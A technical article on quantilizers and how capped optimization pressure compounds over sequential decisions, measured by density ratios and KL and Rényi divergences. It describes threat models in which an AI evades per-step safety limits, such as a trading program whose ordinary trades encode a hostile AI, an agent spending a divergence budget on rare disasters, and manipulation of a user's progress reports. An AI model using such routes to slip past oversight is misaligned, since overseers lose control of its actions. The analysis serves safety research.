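# Cumulative optimization pressure across repeated bounded decisions

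## Limiting how hard a system optimizes in a single decision

Optimization pressure is the degree to which a system's choices concentrate on options that score well by some measure. A system that picks at random exerts none, and one that always takes the top-scoring option exerts as much as its options allow. In AI safety, the measure is usually a proxy, a score or model-based prediction that stands in for what people want, such as a learned model of human ratings or a trading program's forecast of profit. Optimizing a proxy hard tends to select options that score well for the wrong reasons, so researchers have proposed rules that cap the pressure in each decision. Cumulative optimization pressure is the combined pressure of many such capped decisions when a system, or a group of systems, keeps using the same imperfect proxy to choose. The theory of this combined pressure builds on the theory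 of a single decision, which is short and mostly exact.

### Why the winning score is usually too high

Suppose a planner has noisy estimates of the value of several options, each right on average, and picks the option with the highest estimate. That option usually ranks first partly because it is good and partly because noise raised its estimate, so its estimate is too high on average. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect. In its example, which the EA Forum's *Optimizer’s curse* reproduces, three options are all truly worth zero, and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a planner who trusts it overestimates the option's value by 0.85 on average. With thirty such options, the average overestimate is about 2, because each extra option is another chance for a large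 error.

Expected disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart, though more slowly than the original article reported. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction gives it as 0.54 when the true values are one unit apart (the article gave 0.22), 0.21 when they are two units apart, and 0.07 at three. With values one unit apart, the planner still picks the best option 73% of the time.

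Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy that pulls each estimate towards its prior expectation, and pulls noisier estimates more strongly. This removes the disappointment, provided that the analyst knows how large the errors tend to be, but it may not change the choice. If all the estimates are equally noisy and have the same prior expectation, the adjustment doesn't change their order, so the planner takes the same option with a less optimistic forecast.

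Disappointment alone does no damage. Every option in the illustration is worth the same, so choosing any of them loses nothing. Damage comes when the options with the most inflated scores are also bad ones. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three options. A text generator ordinarily produces output 1 or output 2, each 49% of the time, and output 3 the remaining 2%. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The proxy is a weighted average of true quality (60%) and a spurious feature that output 3 has in abundance (40%), which gives scores of 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. In ordinary use the proxy looks sound, because output 1 beats output 2 on both quality and score and output 3 is rare. A system that maximizes the proxy produces output 3 every time, which lowers average quality from 0.74 to 0.4.

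### Measuring the distance from ordinary behaviour

The 49–49–2 split is a base distribution. It describes ordinary behaviour, such as that of human operators, with which a system's behaviour is compared. An option's density ratio is the system's probability of choosing it divided by its probability under the base distribution. For the maximizer, output 3 has a density ratio of 1/0.02 = 50, and the other two outputs have a ratio of zero.

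Two common measures turn these ratios into one number. KL divergence is the average, over the system's own choices, of the logarithm of the density ratio. Max-divergence is the logarithm of the largest density ratio. Both are in nats if the logarithm is natural and in bits if it is base 2, and one bit is about 0.69 nats. The maximizer always makes the same choice, so both measures equal 3.9 nats, or 5.6 bits.

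KL divergence and max-divergence can differ greatly when a system occasionally does something that the base distribution almost never does. Suppose there are two options, one harmless and one disastrous, and the disastrous one has a base probability of one in a million. A system that chooses it one time in a thousand has a density ratio of 1,000 there and a max-divergence of 6.9 nats. Its KL divergence is only about 0.006 nats, because KL divergence averages the log ratio over the system's choices, and only one in a thousand of those is disastrous. A cap of 0.01 nats on KL divergence would therefore allow this system, although its expected harm is a thousand times that of the base distribution.

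### The quantilizer and its guarantee

In a 2016 workshop paper, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the q-quantilizer, a decision rule that caps the density ratio directly. It ranks the options by the proxy, keeps the top options that together make up a fraction q of the base distribution's probability, and samples from them in proportion to their base probabilities. If an option straddles the cutoff, only the part of its probability needed to reach q counts. At q = 1 the rule imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches zero it approaches maximizing the proxy over the options the base distribution could produce.

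For the three outputs and q = 1/2, the kept half consists of all of output 3 and nearly all of output 1:

| | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Proxy score | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Base probability | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| Probability under the ½-quantilizer | 0.96 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Density ratio | 1.96 | 0 | 2 |

Average quality is now 0.88, better than either the base distribution or the maximizer. Reducing q further lowers the average. It is 0.80 at q = 0.1 and 0.70 at q = 0.05, which is below the base distribution's average. At q = 0.02, the quantilizer becomes the maximizer.

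Nobody can work out the best q this way without knowing the true qualities. The case for quantilizers rests instead on a bound that needs no such knowledge. Write b(a) for the base probability of option a, Q(a) for the quantilizer's probability, and c(a) for some cost, never negative, that the proxy leaves out. The quantilizer keeps a fraction q of the base probability and scales it up to 1, so Q(a) ≤ b(a)/q for every option. Multiply both sides by c(a) and add over all options:

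Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ b(a)c(a)

The left side is the quantilizer's expected cost, and the sum on the right is the expected cost of ordinary behaviour. The argument does not depend on what c is, so the bound covers even a cost that occurs exactly where the proxy is most mistaken. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced Taylor's work, states that a 0.1-quantilizer has at most 10 times the expected cost of the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times.

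No rule with a looser density ratio can match this bound. Suppose a rule chooses some option a* with probability greater than b(a*)/q. If that option has a cost of 1/b(a*) and every other option has a cost of zero, ordinary behaviour has an expected cost of exactly 1, while the rule has an expected cost of more than 1/q. Keeping the expected cost to at most 1/q times the ordinary cost, for every cost function, is therefore equivalent to keeping the density ratio to at most 1/q on every option. Among the rules that meet this cap, the quantilizer also gets the highest expected proxy score, because it gives the top-ranked options all the probability the cap allows and gives the rest none.

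The result counts against some natural alternatives, such as having the system maximize a weighted sum of the proxy and some measure of similarity to human behaviour. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, pointed out that such a rule still settles on one action. Where actions form a continuum, any single action has a base probability of zero, so the possible loss has no limit.

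### Selection in bits, and best-of-n sampling

A quantilizer applies log2(1/q) bits of selection. Choosing from the best half of ordinary behaviour uses one bit, the best quarter two, and the best 1/1024 ten. This number is the quantilizer's max-divergence, and it is also the KL divergence when the cut-off falls between two options, because everything the quantilizer chooses then has the same density ratio, 1/q. In the three-output example, the cut-off splits output 1, so the KL divergence is 0.97 bits instead of one.

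Ten bits are enough to pick out one of 1,024 random draws from the base distribution, and there is a 63% chance that at least one of those draws lies in the top 1/1024. Best-of-n sampling, which is widely used with language models, is similar. It draws n responses from the model, scores each with a learned reward model, and returns the one with the highest score. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, proved that the method achieves the best possible win rate in pairwise comparisons when n is well tuned, under mild conditions on the two models. When n is large, the method remains open to reward hacking, where the chosen response has a high score but low real quality.

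Best-of-n has a density ratio of at most n. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) derived its exact distribution in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. Let F be the chance that a single draw scores no higher than a given response, and G the chance that it scores strictly lower. If no two responses tie, best-of-n returns that response with probability Fⁿ − Gⁿ, and its base probability is F − G. The ratio of these probabilities is Fⁿ⁻¹ + Fⁿ⁻²G + … + Gⁿ⁻¹, a sum of n terms that are each at most 1. The quantilizer's guarantee therefore applies to best-of-n, with n in place of 1/q. The guarantee also follows without algebra. The returned response is one of the n draws, so its cost cannot exceed their total cost, which on average is n times the expected cost of a single draw.

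The density ratio of best-of-n is at most n, and it may be far below that. Beirami and colleagues give the example of two equally likely responses. Best-of-n returns the better one with probability 1 − 1/2ⁿ, so its density ratio stays under 2 for any number of samples. The KL divergence of best-of-n is at most ln n − (n−1)/n nats, which is less than the ln n that a density ratio of n would allow. The Rényi divergences are a family of measures between KL divergence and max-divergence, with a parameter α that sets how heavily the largest ratios are weighted. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives a bound for best-of-n that rises from the KL bound at α = 1 to ln n as α approaches infinity.

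### What the guarantee assumes

Limiting expected harm to a multiple of its ordinary level is useful only if that level is low. If human operators cause a disaster once in a million decisions, a 0.01-quantilizer causes one at most once in ten thousand. If they cause one in every fifty, the same bound exceeds 100% and rules nothing out. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) includes a small worked example with two faulty proxies and one base distribution, whose average true reward is 0.31. The first proxy overrates outputs that are rare and poor. Unrestricted optimization of this proxy raises the true reward to about 0.67, then lowers it to 0.40 as optimization continues, while a restricted family of policies ends at 0.60. The second proxy's error lies close to ordinary behaviour. With this proxy, the restricted family does badly too, and one of its policies has a proxy reward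 of 0.87 but a true reward of 0.04.

The guarantee also assumes that whatever the proxy leaves out can only lower performance. Carey examined a setting where it can also raise performance, called the robust reward problem. True performance is the sum of an explicit reward, which the system observes, and an implicit reward, which is hidden. The system also has demonstrations, which serve as the base distribution. The only information about the implicit reward is that its average over the demonstrations is at least −k. The task is to find the strategy with the best guaranteed performance across all implicit rewards that satisfy this bound. The answer depends on how high and how low the implicit reward can go.

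If the implicit reward can never be positive, quantilization guarantees performance of at least its expected explicit reward minus k/q, and for a suitable q no other strategy can guarantee more. If the implicit reward can be as high as c, the guarantee is lower by a further (1−q)c/q, because hidden benefits in the demonstrations may have masked hidden harms.

If the implicit reward instead has a floor of −c and no ceiling, one of the two extremes, plain optimization or imitation, does better. Optimization guarantees the highest explicit reward minus c, since no action can lose more than c in implicit reward. Imitation guarantees the demonstrations' average explicit reward minus k. No strategy can guarantee more than the larger of these two figures, so optimization is the better choice when the highest explicit reward exceeds the demonstrations' average by more than c − k.

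If hidden harms and benefits are both unbounded, only exact imitation guarantees anything. Suppose half of the demonstrated actions have a hidden benefit of 1,000 and the other half a hidden harm of 1,000. The average is zero, so the demonstrations look harmless overall, but a ½-quantilizer may keep only the harmful half. This problem is serious for ambitious tasks, where ordinary actions can have large consequences in both directions. MIRI's announcement lists it among the known weaknesses.

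Carey also ran three small experiments with simulated tasks and human demonstrations: a car that must climb out of a valley, a one-legged hopping robot and a pinball game. The optimizers all gamed their proxies. The hopper, for instance, earned its explicit reward for leaning forward, and fell over. Quantilizers did better than the optimizers on all three tasks, but a quantilizer clearly beat simple imitation only on the hopper, at q = 0.01. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task where the theoretical guarantee for quantilizers applies. Training may explain part of the gap, since the quantilizers were neural networks that learned from a few hundred to a few thousand recorded games and only approximated the distribution in the theorem.

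In the theory behind these experiments, one "action" is a policy for an entire game, and the rewards are totals over the whole episode. The 1/q bound applies only to a single choice, though that choice can be of any size, from one word to a year's plan. Deployed systems rarely make only one choice. A trading program, for example, places another order a minute later, ranking its options by the same flawed forecast. MIRI noted at the outset that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. This leaves open how much total harm a system can do over a thousand choices if it keeps the density ratio of each one to 2.

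## Why mild selection multiplies over a sequence of decisions

If a system caps the density ratio of each of a thousand choices at 2, and each choice does its own separate damage, the total harm is at most twice the ordinary amount. If the harm comes only from a particular combination of choices, the same cap allows up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times the ordinary harm, a bound too large to be useful in practice.

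### How density ratios combine

Take a system that makes T choices in a row, each with a density ratio of at most 1/q whatever has happened before. The probability of the whole sequence is the probability of the first choice, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. The same holds for the base distribution, so the density ratio of the sequence is the product of the separate ratios:

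(system's probability of the sequence) / (base probability of the sequence) ≤ (1/q)ᵀ

Chance events between the choices don't change how selection multiplies. A market, for example, responds to a given order with the same probabilities whether a person or a program placed it, so those probabilities cancel when the system is compared with the base distribution. The cost argument for a single decision then applies to the whole sequence, treated as one option. For any cost that is never negative, the system's expected cost is at most (1/q)ᵀ times that of the base distribution. Selection measured in bits adds across decisions, so T choices, each from the better half of the options, use T bits.

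Taylor worked through a small case in 2015. A player plays two games, and in each names a number between 0 and 1 and scores that number. Ordinary players pick uniformly at random. A quantilizer with q = 12.5% that treats the games separately names a number between 0.875 and 1 in each. If it treats the pair as one decision, it picks from the best eighth of all pairs, those that add up to at least 1.5.

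Suppose that harm occurs only when both numbers are above 0.875. Ordinary players get such a pair in one round out of 64. The quantilizer that plays the games separately gets one every round, which is 64 times as often. The quantilizer that chooses pairs gets one in every eight rounds, or 8 times as often as ordinary players, which is the most that q = 12.5% allows for a single decision.

Separate play also has a higher average total, at 1.875 against 1.667 for pairs and 1 for ordinary players. It scores higher than pairs because it uses six bits of selection instead of three. To hold separate play to an overall ratio of 8, the quantilizer would have to keep the top 35% in each game, which would lower its average total to 1.646. This is close to the total for pairs, so with only two games, nearly all of the difference between the two methods comes from the amount of selection.

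### When the harms add up

A cost is additive if the total harm is a sum of separate harms, one for each choice. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, even when the choices depend on each other. Each term is at most 1/q times its ordinary level, so the total is too:

E[c₁ + … + c_T] ≤ (1/q) · (ordinary cost of choice 1 + … + ordinary cost of choice T)

The factor stays at 1/q however long the sequence is. Total harm still grows with T, because ordinary behaviour also does more harm over more choices. The derivation assumes that the choices are separate games, in which no choice changes how much harm ordinary behaviour would do in a later one. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment theorist, has extended quantilizers to Markov decision processes, where earlier choices do affect later situations.

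The additive bound covers only the expected total, not the chance that the total passes some threshold. *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (2026) proves that two strategies can have identical cost distributions at every stage and still differ in how often they exceed a total budget. For example, suppose there are two stages, each costing 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the budget is 1. If the two costs always match, the total is 2 in half of all runs and exceeds the budget, whereas if they always differ, the total is always exactly 1 and stays within it.

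The trading program's chance of bankruptcy can grow faster than its expected losses, because the firm goes bankrupt only if several losses occur. Suppose each of 40 trades ordinarily has a 1% chance of a large loss, independently of the others, and three large losses bankrupt the firm. A cap of 2 on each density ratio lets the chance of a large loss rise to 2% per trade. The expected number of large losses at most doubles, from 0.4 to 0.8, but the chance of bankruptcy can rise sixfold, from about 0.75% to 4.6%.

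### A harmful program made of ordinary trades

Taylor also described a case where all the harm comes from the combination of decisions. Every minute, a program either buys or sells one Google share, and the base distribution makes the two equally likely. Another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1. After a million minutes, or about 23 months of continuous trading, it runs the resulting file as software.

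Suppose the trades match, bit for bit, the source code of a hostile AI. The program makes each trade with probability 1, while the base distribution makes it with probability 1/2, so each density ratio is 2. An overseer who assumes that harm simply adds up across trades would conclude that the program is at most twice as harmful as tossing a coin every minute. But the density ratio for the whole sequence of one million trades is 2 to the power of one million, a number with about 301,000 digits.

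Taylor did not expect a real quantilizer to do this. One that ranked each trade by forecast profit would produce the harmful file only by an absurd coincidence. But the cap on each trade does not help prevent it, because the harmful sequence satisfies the cap at every minute.

The example also limits MIRI's argument, in its announcement of quantilizers, that a quantilizer is less likely to seize resources if doing so is a bizarre policy under the base distribution. This is true of a system that chooses a whole policy at once, because the policy's tiny base probability limits how likely the system is to pick it. That limit does not apply to a system that chooses step by step, because a bizarre policy can consist entirely of ordinary steps.

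### A planner with 40 steps

A planner might carry out a task in 40 steps and keep the better half of its options at each one, which at most doubles any option's probability. If one seriously harmful sequence of steps has a base probability of 10⁻¹², the bound on the planner's probability of producing it is 2⁴⁰ × 10⁻¹², or about 1.1. That bound is above 1, so it rules nothing out. If the harms instead added up across steps, the same limit on each step would hold their total to twice its ordinary value.

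The planner can reach this worst case. Suppose each step offers two options that operators take equally often. Any given sequence of 40 steps then has a base probability of 2⁻⁴⁰, just under 10⁻¹². If the proxy scores the harmful sequence's option higher at every step, the planner produces that sequence in every run. Someone who inspected any single step would find an action that operators take half the time.

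Limiting the whole run would prevent this but make the planner less useful. The table gives the joint bound for runs of different lengths, with the base probability of the harmful sequence held at 10⁻¹². It also shows how much of the base distribution a planner could keep at each step if the whole run had to meet a q of 0.1, shared equally between the steps.

| Steps | Highest probability of the harmful sequence, keeping the better half at each step | Share kept at each step for an overall q of 0.1 |
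|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 in a trillion | 10% |
| 10 | 1 in a billion | 79% |
| 20 | 1 in a million | 89% |
| 30 | 1 in a thousand | 93% |
| 40 | no limit | 94% |

With 40 steps, the planner may discard only the worst 6% of its options at each step, and otherwise it behaves as operators do. Taylor's number game, extended to 40 rounds, shows how much this limit lowers the score. Ordinary players average 20, while a player who keeps the better half in each round averages 30 and one who keeps the top 94% averages 21.1.

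Choosing among complete plans recovers part of the loss. A player who samples from the best 10% of whole 40-round plans scores about 23.2, under the same overall ratio of 10. The choice between whole plans and single steps therefore matters much more over 40 rounds than over two. But the player has to forecast and compare whole plans before taking the first step, which is difficult if later options depend on how the world responds.

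For some tasks, any limit on the whole run seriously handicaps the AI. Ordinary behaviour almost never produces a cure for cancer, for example. If operators would succeed one time in a billion, an overall ratio of 10 allows the AI to succeed at most one time in a hundred million. A long chain of mildly selected steps can raise the chance of success much more than this, but it can raise the chance of an equally rare harm just as much.

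### What each step aims at

The worst case requires a proxy that ranks the harmful option higher every time. If the proxy's ranking is unrelated to the harm, selection does not make the harm more likely on average. In the example with two options per step, suppose the proxy ranks the harmful sequence's option higher with probability p at each step, independently. The planner then completes the sequence with probability p⁴⁰. At p = 0.5 this equals the base probability, about one in a trillion. Even a weak tendency to rank the harmful steps higher compounds over a long run, so the probability rises to about one in 750 million at p = 0.6, one in 100,000 at p = 0.75, and 1.5% at p = 0.9.

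Charlie Steiner, who writes on AI alignment, argued in an online discussion with Kosoy that a long-term goal could produce such a tendency. Steiner's example was an AI that places enormous value on turning off the stars until the universe is colder. No single action does that, so the AI would rate each small, human-looking action by how well it leads towards that future, and repeatedly sample from the better ones. Steiner concluded that iterated quantilization has "much worse bounds" than a single quantilization over the whole game.

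Kosoy answered that the proposal under discussion works differently. A user works on a difficult task and keeps reporting how likely they are to succeed or fail, and by when, if they carry on alone. The AI takes over for a short manoeuvre, with the user's own behaviour as the base distribution. It ranks its options by the chance of success that the user will report at the end of the manoeuvre, then repeats the process from the new situation. It never plans a route towards a distant goal. Steiner accepted the correction but added that the scheme "puts a lot of weight on these estimates".

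Kosoy's reply does not change the product bound. If each manoeuvre keeps the better half, a harmful combination of actions spread over 40 manoeuvres can still be 2⁴⁰ times as likely as under the user's own behaviour. The scheme's protection comes instead from removing the long-term goal that would favour the same harmful sequence at every step, and from focusing on a danger that behaves like an additive harm. That danger is that the AI gets a good report by manipulating the user or hacking the user's reporting channel.

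Let ε be the chance that such corruption would occur during one manoeuvre if the user acted alone. With the AI in charge, the chance is at most ε/q. The chance of corruption in at least one of T manoeuvres is at most the sum of these bounds, Tε/q. For 40 manoeuvres with q = 1/2 and ε = 1 in 10,000, this bound is 0.8%.

The sum holds only if ε stays small in every new situation the AI creates. Kosoy infers that it does from the user's reports, because corruption counts as failure. If the user reports that they expect to fail eventually, but not soon, this implies that corruption is unlikely in the near future. If the next report implies the same, the AI can carry out another manoeuvre. But the margin can disappear quickly. One participant in the discussion imagined a user who might eat a pot brownie, which would make them more optimistic about the task and worse at it. If the user would do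 this 1% of the time, an AI that picks the most promising of five samples of the user's behaviour may bring it about up to 5% of the time, and the bound reaches 100% after twenty such manoeuvres.

Kosoy's reply depends on the assumption that an uncorrupted user judges the situation correctly, but an honest user can still be wrong. In Taylor's trading example, a user who didn't know about the second computer would report good progress until the last minute, even though nobody had manipulated them. Ranking trades by those reports does not push the AI towards the harmful program, so it would probably never write it. But the limit on corruption gives no protection if the user's mistakes happen to favour the wrong trades.

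Steiner had raised a similar worry about chess. Computers play so much better than people that people may misjudge many of the moves that both rate highly. Kosoy replied that a user can trust a move without understanding it if they know that an exhaustive search produced it. That may work for chess, where the rules define success exactly. For most tasks, an exhaustive search would rely on a model of the world, which the user would then have to trust.

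### Costs between additive and joint

Taylor left open whether some assumption about cost, weaker than additivity, would permit separate quantilization and still rule out the trading scenario. One such assumption might be a limit on how many choices a single harm can involve. Suppose every harm depends on at most k of the T choices, the total cost is the sum of these harms, and the base distribution makes each choice independently of the others. Applying the product bound to each group of k choices then shows that the expected total cost grows by a factor of at most (1/q)ᵏ, however long the run is. Additive cost is the case k = 1, and unrestricted cost is the case k = T. For the 40-step planner, harms that need three choices can become at most eight times as frequent. But k is hard to know, and for the trading program it could be close to a million.

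Submodular cost, a concept from optimization theory, is another candidate. Label each choice in a run as risky or safe. A cost is submodular if a risky choice never adds more harm when the run already contains other risky choices. Leaks of the same secret are an example, since the second leak usually does less damage than the first. Suppose the base distribution again makes its choices independently, a run with no risky choices does no harm, and extra risky choices never reduce the harm. Separate quantilization then keeps the factor at 1/q, as with additive cost. The cap makes each risky choice at most 1/q times as likely as under the base distribution, whatever came before it. Because the harm each risky choice adds doesn't grow as others accumulate, raising all their probabilities by some factor raises the expected harm by at most that factor.

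The argument needs a cap on each choice that holds after every possible history. If an auditor checks only how often each choice is risky, averaged over many runs, risky choices can cluster in the same runs without changing the averages. The correlation gap measures how much harm this clustering can add. It is the highest expected cost under any pattern of dependence, divided by the expected cost when the choices are independent, with the same individual probabilities in both cases. *Correlation Robust Stochastic Optimization* (2009) gives e/(e−1), about 1.58, as the gap for submodular costs. With a cap of 2 on each choice, the overall factor for such costs is therefore at most about 3.2, even if the cap holds only on average. *Dimension Dependent Correlation Gap Bounds under Restricted Independence* (2026) notes that calculating the worst case for a particular cost is NP-hard in general.

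Clustering does far more damage if the harm is supermodular, meaning that a further risky choice adds at least as much harm when the run already contains others. *Correlation Robust Stochastic Optimization* gives supermodular examples in which the gap grows in proportion to 2ⁿ for n choices. For example, suppose a single coin toss at the start of a run makes all 40 choices risky on heads and all 40 safe on tails. Each choice is risky half the time, just as it would be with 40 separate tosses, but a harm that requires all 40 risky choices now occurs in half of all runs instead of about one in a trillion.

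Taylor's trading program has a cost of this kind, because the program does no damage until every bit is in place. An overseer who assumes submodular or additive costs would miss it. Submodularity therefore widens the range of harms for which separate quantilization is acceptable, but it doesn't meet Taylor's second condition.

A reply to Taylor proposed a different restriction, to costs that an efficient learning algorithm could represent. Developers could then train a model of the worst such cost alongside the quantilizer. The same discussion produced a variant that needs no model of harm. A second system sees what the AI did and bets, at fixed odds, on whether the AI or the base distribution produced it. If the AI makes some sequence much more likely than the base distribution does, a good enough bettor can profit. In the trading case, the bettor would have to examine the whole file and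 recognize it as a program, since each trade on its own looks like a coin toss.

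## Adding up divergence over a whole trajectory

The product of density ratios bounds the most extreme sequence a system could produce. Developers of language models more often limit KL divergence, which adds up exactly over a run. But when the harm is very rare, a small total KL divergence rules out far less than an equally small max-divergence.

### The chain rule

A trajectory is the whole sequence of states and actions in one run. Its density ratio is the product of the ratios of the separate choices, so its logarithm is a sum:

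ln(ratio of trajectory) = ln(ratio of choice 1) + … + ln(ratio of choice T)

Average both sides over the system's own runs. The left side becomes the KL divergence of the trajectory. Each term on the right becomes the KL divergence of one step given everything before it, averaged over the histories that the system reaches:

KL(trajectory) = E[KL(step 1) + … + KL(step T)]

This is the chain rule, an equality that holds even if later steps depend on earlier ones, provided that each step's divergence takes the history into account. In the earlier example, one coin toss at the start of a run makes all 40 choices risky or all 40 safe, while the base distribution uses a separate toss for each. An auditor who compares only how often each choice is risky finds no divergence at any step, and so a total of zero. But given the history, every choice after the first is certain and contributes ln 2, so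 the true total is 39 × ln 2, or about 27 nats. Adding up divergences computed from each step's frequencies is correct only when the steps are independent, the case that *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers.

In continuous time, the sum becomes an integral. *Trajectory-Regularized Stochastic Optimal Control via KL Divergence* (Kim and Sreenath, 2026) studies systems with random noise and a drift that a controller can influence. If the controller changes only the drift, the trajectory's KL divergence is half the expected integral of the squared change in drift, scaled by the noise. If the controller also changes the noise, the noise no longer cancels in the comparison and the formula can fail.

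### From a cap on each step to a total

If the KL divergence of each step is at most d after every possible history, then by the chain rule the total divergence over T steps is at most Td. A cap of 0.025 nats per step therefore allows up to 1 nat over 40 steps.

For runs with no fixed end, reinforcement learning usually discounts the future, multiplying whatever happens t steps from now by γᵗ, where γ is slightly below 1. The discounted total is then at most

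d + γd + γ²d + … = d/(1 − γ)

With d = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this is 1 nat. But a discounted sum is the expected divergence up to a random stopping time. As Kim and Sreenath point out, it is not the KL divergence of the endless trajectory. In discrete steps, the random stopping time corresponds to a run that continues after each step with probability γ, so it lasts 100 steps on average when γ = 0.99. A run that lasts 1,000 steps can accumulate 10 nats under the same cap.

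The difference matters more if the only limit is on the discounted total, because late divergence then adds almost nothing to that total. Taking an action with probability 1 when its base probability is 10⁻¹² adds 27.6 nats of divergence. At step 1,000, discounting reduces this to about 0.001 nats, so a limit of 1 nat on the discounted total barely restricts the action.

The same arithmetic applies to errors in a simulator. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (Kim and Sreenath, 2026) allows the real world's response to each action to diverge from the simulator's by at most ε nats, and trains a controller against the worst case. By the chain rule, a 40-step run in the real world can diverge from the simulated run by up to 40ε nats, even if the controller behaves identically in both.

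### How the other measures combine

The Rényi divergences run from KL divergence at order α = 1 to max-divergence at infinite order. At orders in between, the definition is

D_α = (1/(α − 1)) · ln E_B[ratioᵅ]

where E_B is the average over the base distribution. van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, show that the divergence never falls as the order rises, so a cap at a higher order is at least as strict.

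Chi-squared divergence is the average of (ratio − 1)² under the base distribution. Adding 1 gives the average squared ratio, and the Rényi divergence of order 2 is the natural log of that average, ln(1 + χ²).

For a quantilizer whose cut-off falls between two options, the Rényi divergence is ln(1/q) at every order. A planner that keeps the better half of its options at each of 40 steps therefore accumulates 27.7 nats, whether measured by KL divergence, max-divergence or any order between them. The measures differ when a system's density ratio is modest in most runs and very large in a few.

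If the steps are independent, the average of ratioᵅ over the whole trajectory is the product of its averages at each step. Rényi divergences of every order therefore add, and one plus the chi-squared divergence multiplies. A ½-quantilizer has a chi-squared divergence of 1 at each step, so the chi-squared divergence over 40 steps is 2⁴⁰ − 1, or about a trillion.

If later steps depend on earlier ones, KL divergence is the only one of these measures that keeps an exact chain rule. Suppose a fair coin toss in the outside world decides whether a system behaves normally or diverges by 10 nats. If the 10 nats are KL divergence, the total is the average of 0 and 10, or 5 nats. If they are Rényi divergence of order 2, the total is ln(½ + ½e¹⁰), or 9.3 nats. The Rényi total is higher because order 2 squares the probability ratios, which gives much more weight to the branch where they are extreme.

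Caps on each step's divergence still add. Suppose the order-α divergence of step t is at most ρ_t after every history. The last step can then multiply the average of ratioᵅ by at most exp((α − 1)ρ_T), whatever came before it. Repeating this argument backward through the earlier steps bounds the total divergence by ρ₁ + … + ρ_T. The same argument works for max-divergence, though the sum may overestimate the total because a single trajectory may not be able to contain the worst history for every step.

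Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can change the probabilities of a program's outputs, and researchers in the field rely on this kind of sum. *Renyi Differential Privacy* (2017) gives the rule for steps that adapt to earlier results but have caps fixed in advance. *Individual Privacy Accounting via a Renyi Filter* (2020) lets the caps also depend on earlier results, as long as their running sum stays within a fixed budget. A planner under such a rule could diverge more at a difficult step, then return to ordinary behaviour once it had used up its budget. Privacy accounting can also give smaller totals than plain addition, with a reduction related to the square root of the number of steps.

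*From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Renyi Divergences and Back Again* (2019) proves that any divergence that adds over independent steps and satisfies the data-processing inequality is an integral of Rényi divergences. The inequality means that discarding information about the outcomes can't make two distributions look more different. Looking outside the Rényi family for a better additive measure therefore would not help much, and the practical choice is which orders to limit.

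### The chance of a rare disaster

If the max-divergence of the whole run is 1 nat, every sequence is at most e times as likely as under the base distribution. The harmful sequence from the earlier example, with a base probability of b = 10⁻¹², therefore has a probability of at most about 2.7 × 10⁻¹².

For KL divergence, sort all trajectories into two groups, the harmful sequence and everything else. By the data-processing inequality, the divergence between the two-group distributions is at most the total D. If p is the system's probability of the harmful sequence, then

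p · ln(p/b) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − b)) ≤ D

With D = 1 nat, p can be as high as 4.3%, about 16 billion times the limit under max-divergence. An agent can reach this by carrying out the harmful sequence in a random 4.3% of its runs and behaving normally in the rest. The log ratio is about 24.5 in the harmful runs and just below zero in the others, so the average is 1.

Making the sequence rarer hardly helps. At a base probability of 10⁻²⁴, a trillion times lower, the same budget still allows a 2% chance of the sequence. This is because the divergence from causing an event grows only with the logarithm of the event's rarity, and is weighted by how often the agent causes it. Tightening the budget reduces the risk roughly in proportion. At the original base probability of 10⁻¹², the limit is 0.5% for a budget of 0.1 nats and 0.05% for 0.01 nats. It rises to 39% at 10 nats and 74% at 20,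 the two budgets used in an experiment described in a later section. At 27.6 nats, the budget no longer limits the probability at all.

A limit on KL divergence protects much better against changes in common events than in rare ones. By Pinsker's inequality, if the total divergence is D nats, no event's probability can change by more than √(D/2), so a total of 0.02 nats allows a change of at most 10 percentage points. This bound is useful if ordinary behaviour fails 30% of the time, because the failure rate can then rise to at most 40%. It is nearly useless if ordinary behaviour fails once in a trillion runs, because it still allows a failure rate of about 10%.

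Rényi divergences of orders above 1 lie in between. The conversion, which *Renyi Differential Privacy* calls probability preservation, is

p ≤ (eᴰ · b)^((α − 1)/α)

For a total divergence of 1 nat, the bound is 1.6 in a million at order 2 and 4 in 100 billion at order 10. The order-2 bound is the same as the chi-squared bound, p ≤ √((1 + χ²)b).

A KL cap on each step can be much stricter than a cap on the total, even when both allow 1 nat over 40 steps. The agent that causes a disaster in 4.3% of runs diverges very little at the start. Once it is well into the harmful sequence, though, its next choice is almost certain, so with two equally common options it diverges by up to 0.69 nats a step. A cap of 0.025 nats after every history rules this out. The agent can then raise the probability of each harmful option only from 50% to 61%, so it completes the sequence about 3 times in a billion runs.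 The cap is weaker if the harm depends on one extremely rare action, because 0.025 nats at a single step is enough for the agent to take an action of base probability 10⁻¹² in about one run in 800.

### Best-of-n at every step

Best-of-n sampling shows how quickly ordinary amounts of selection add up. Each response has a percentile u, based on its proxy score. For a single draw from the base distribution, u is uniform. The highest of n draws has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, which is also the density ratio because the uniform density is 1. The average logarithm of this ratio over the selected responses is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

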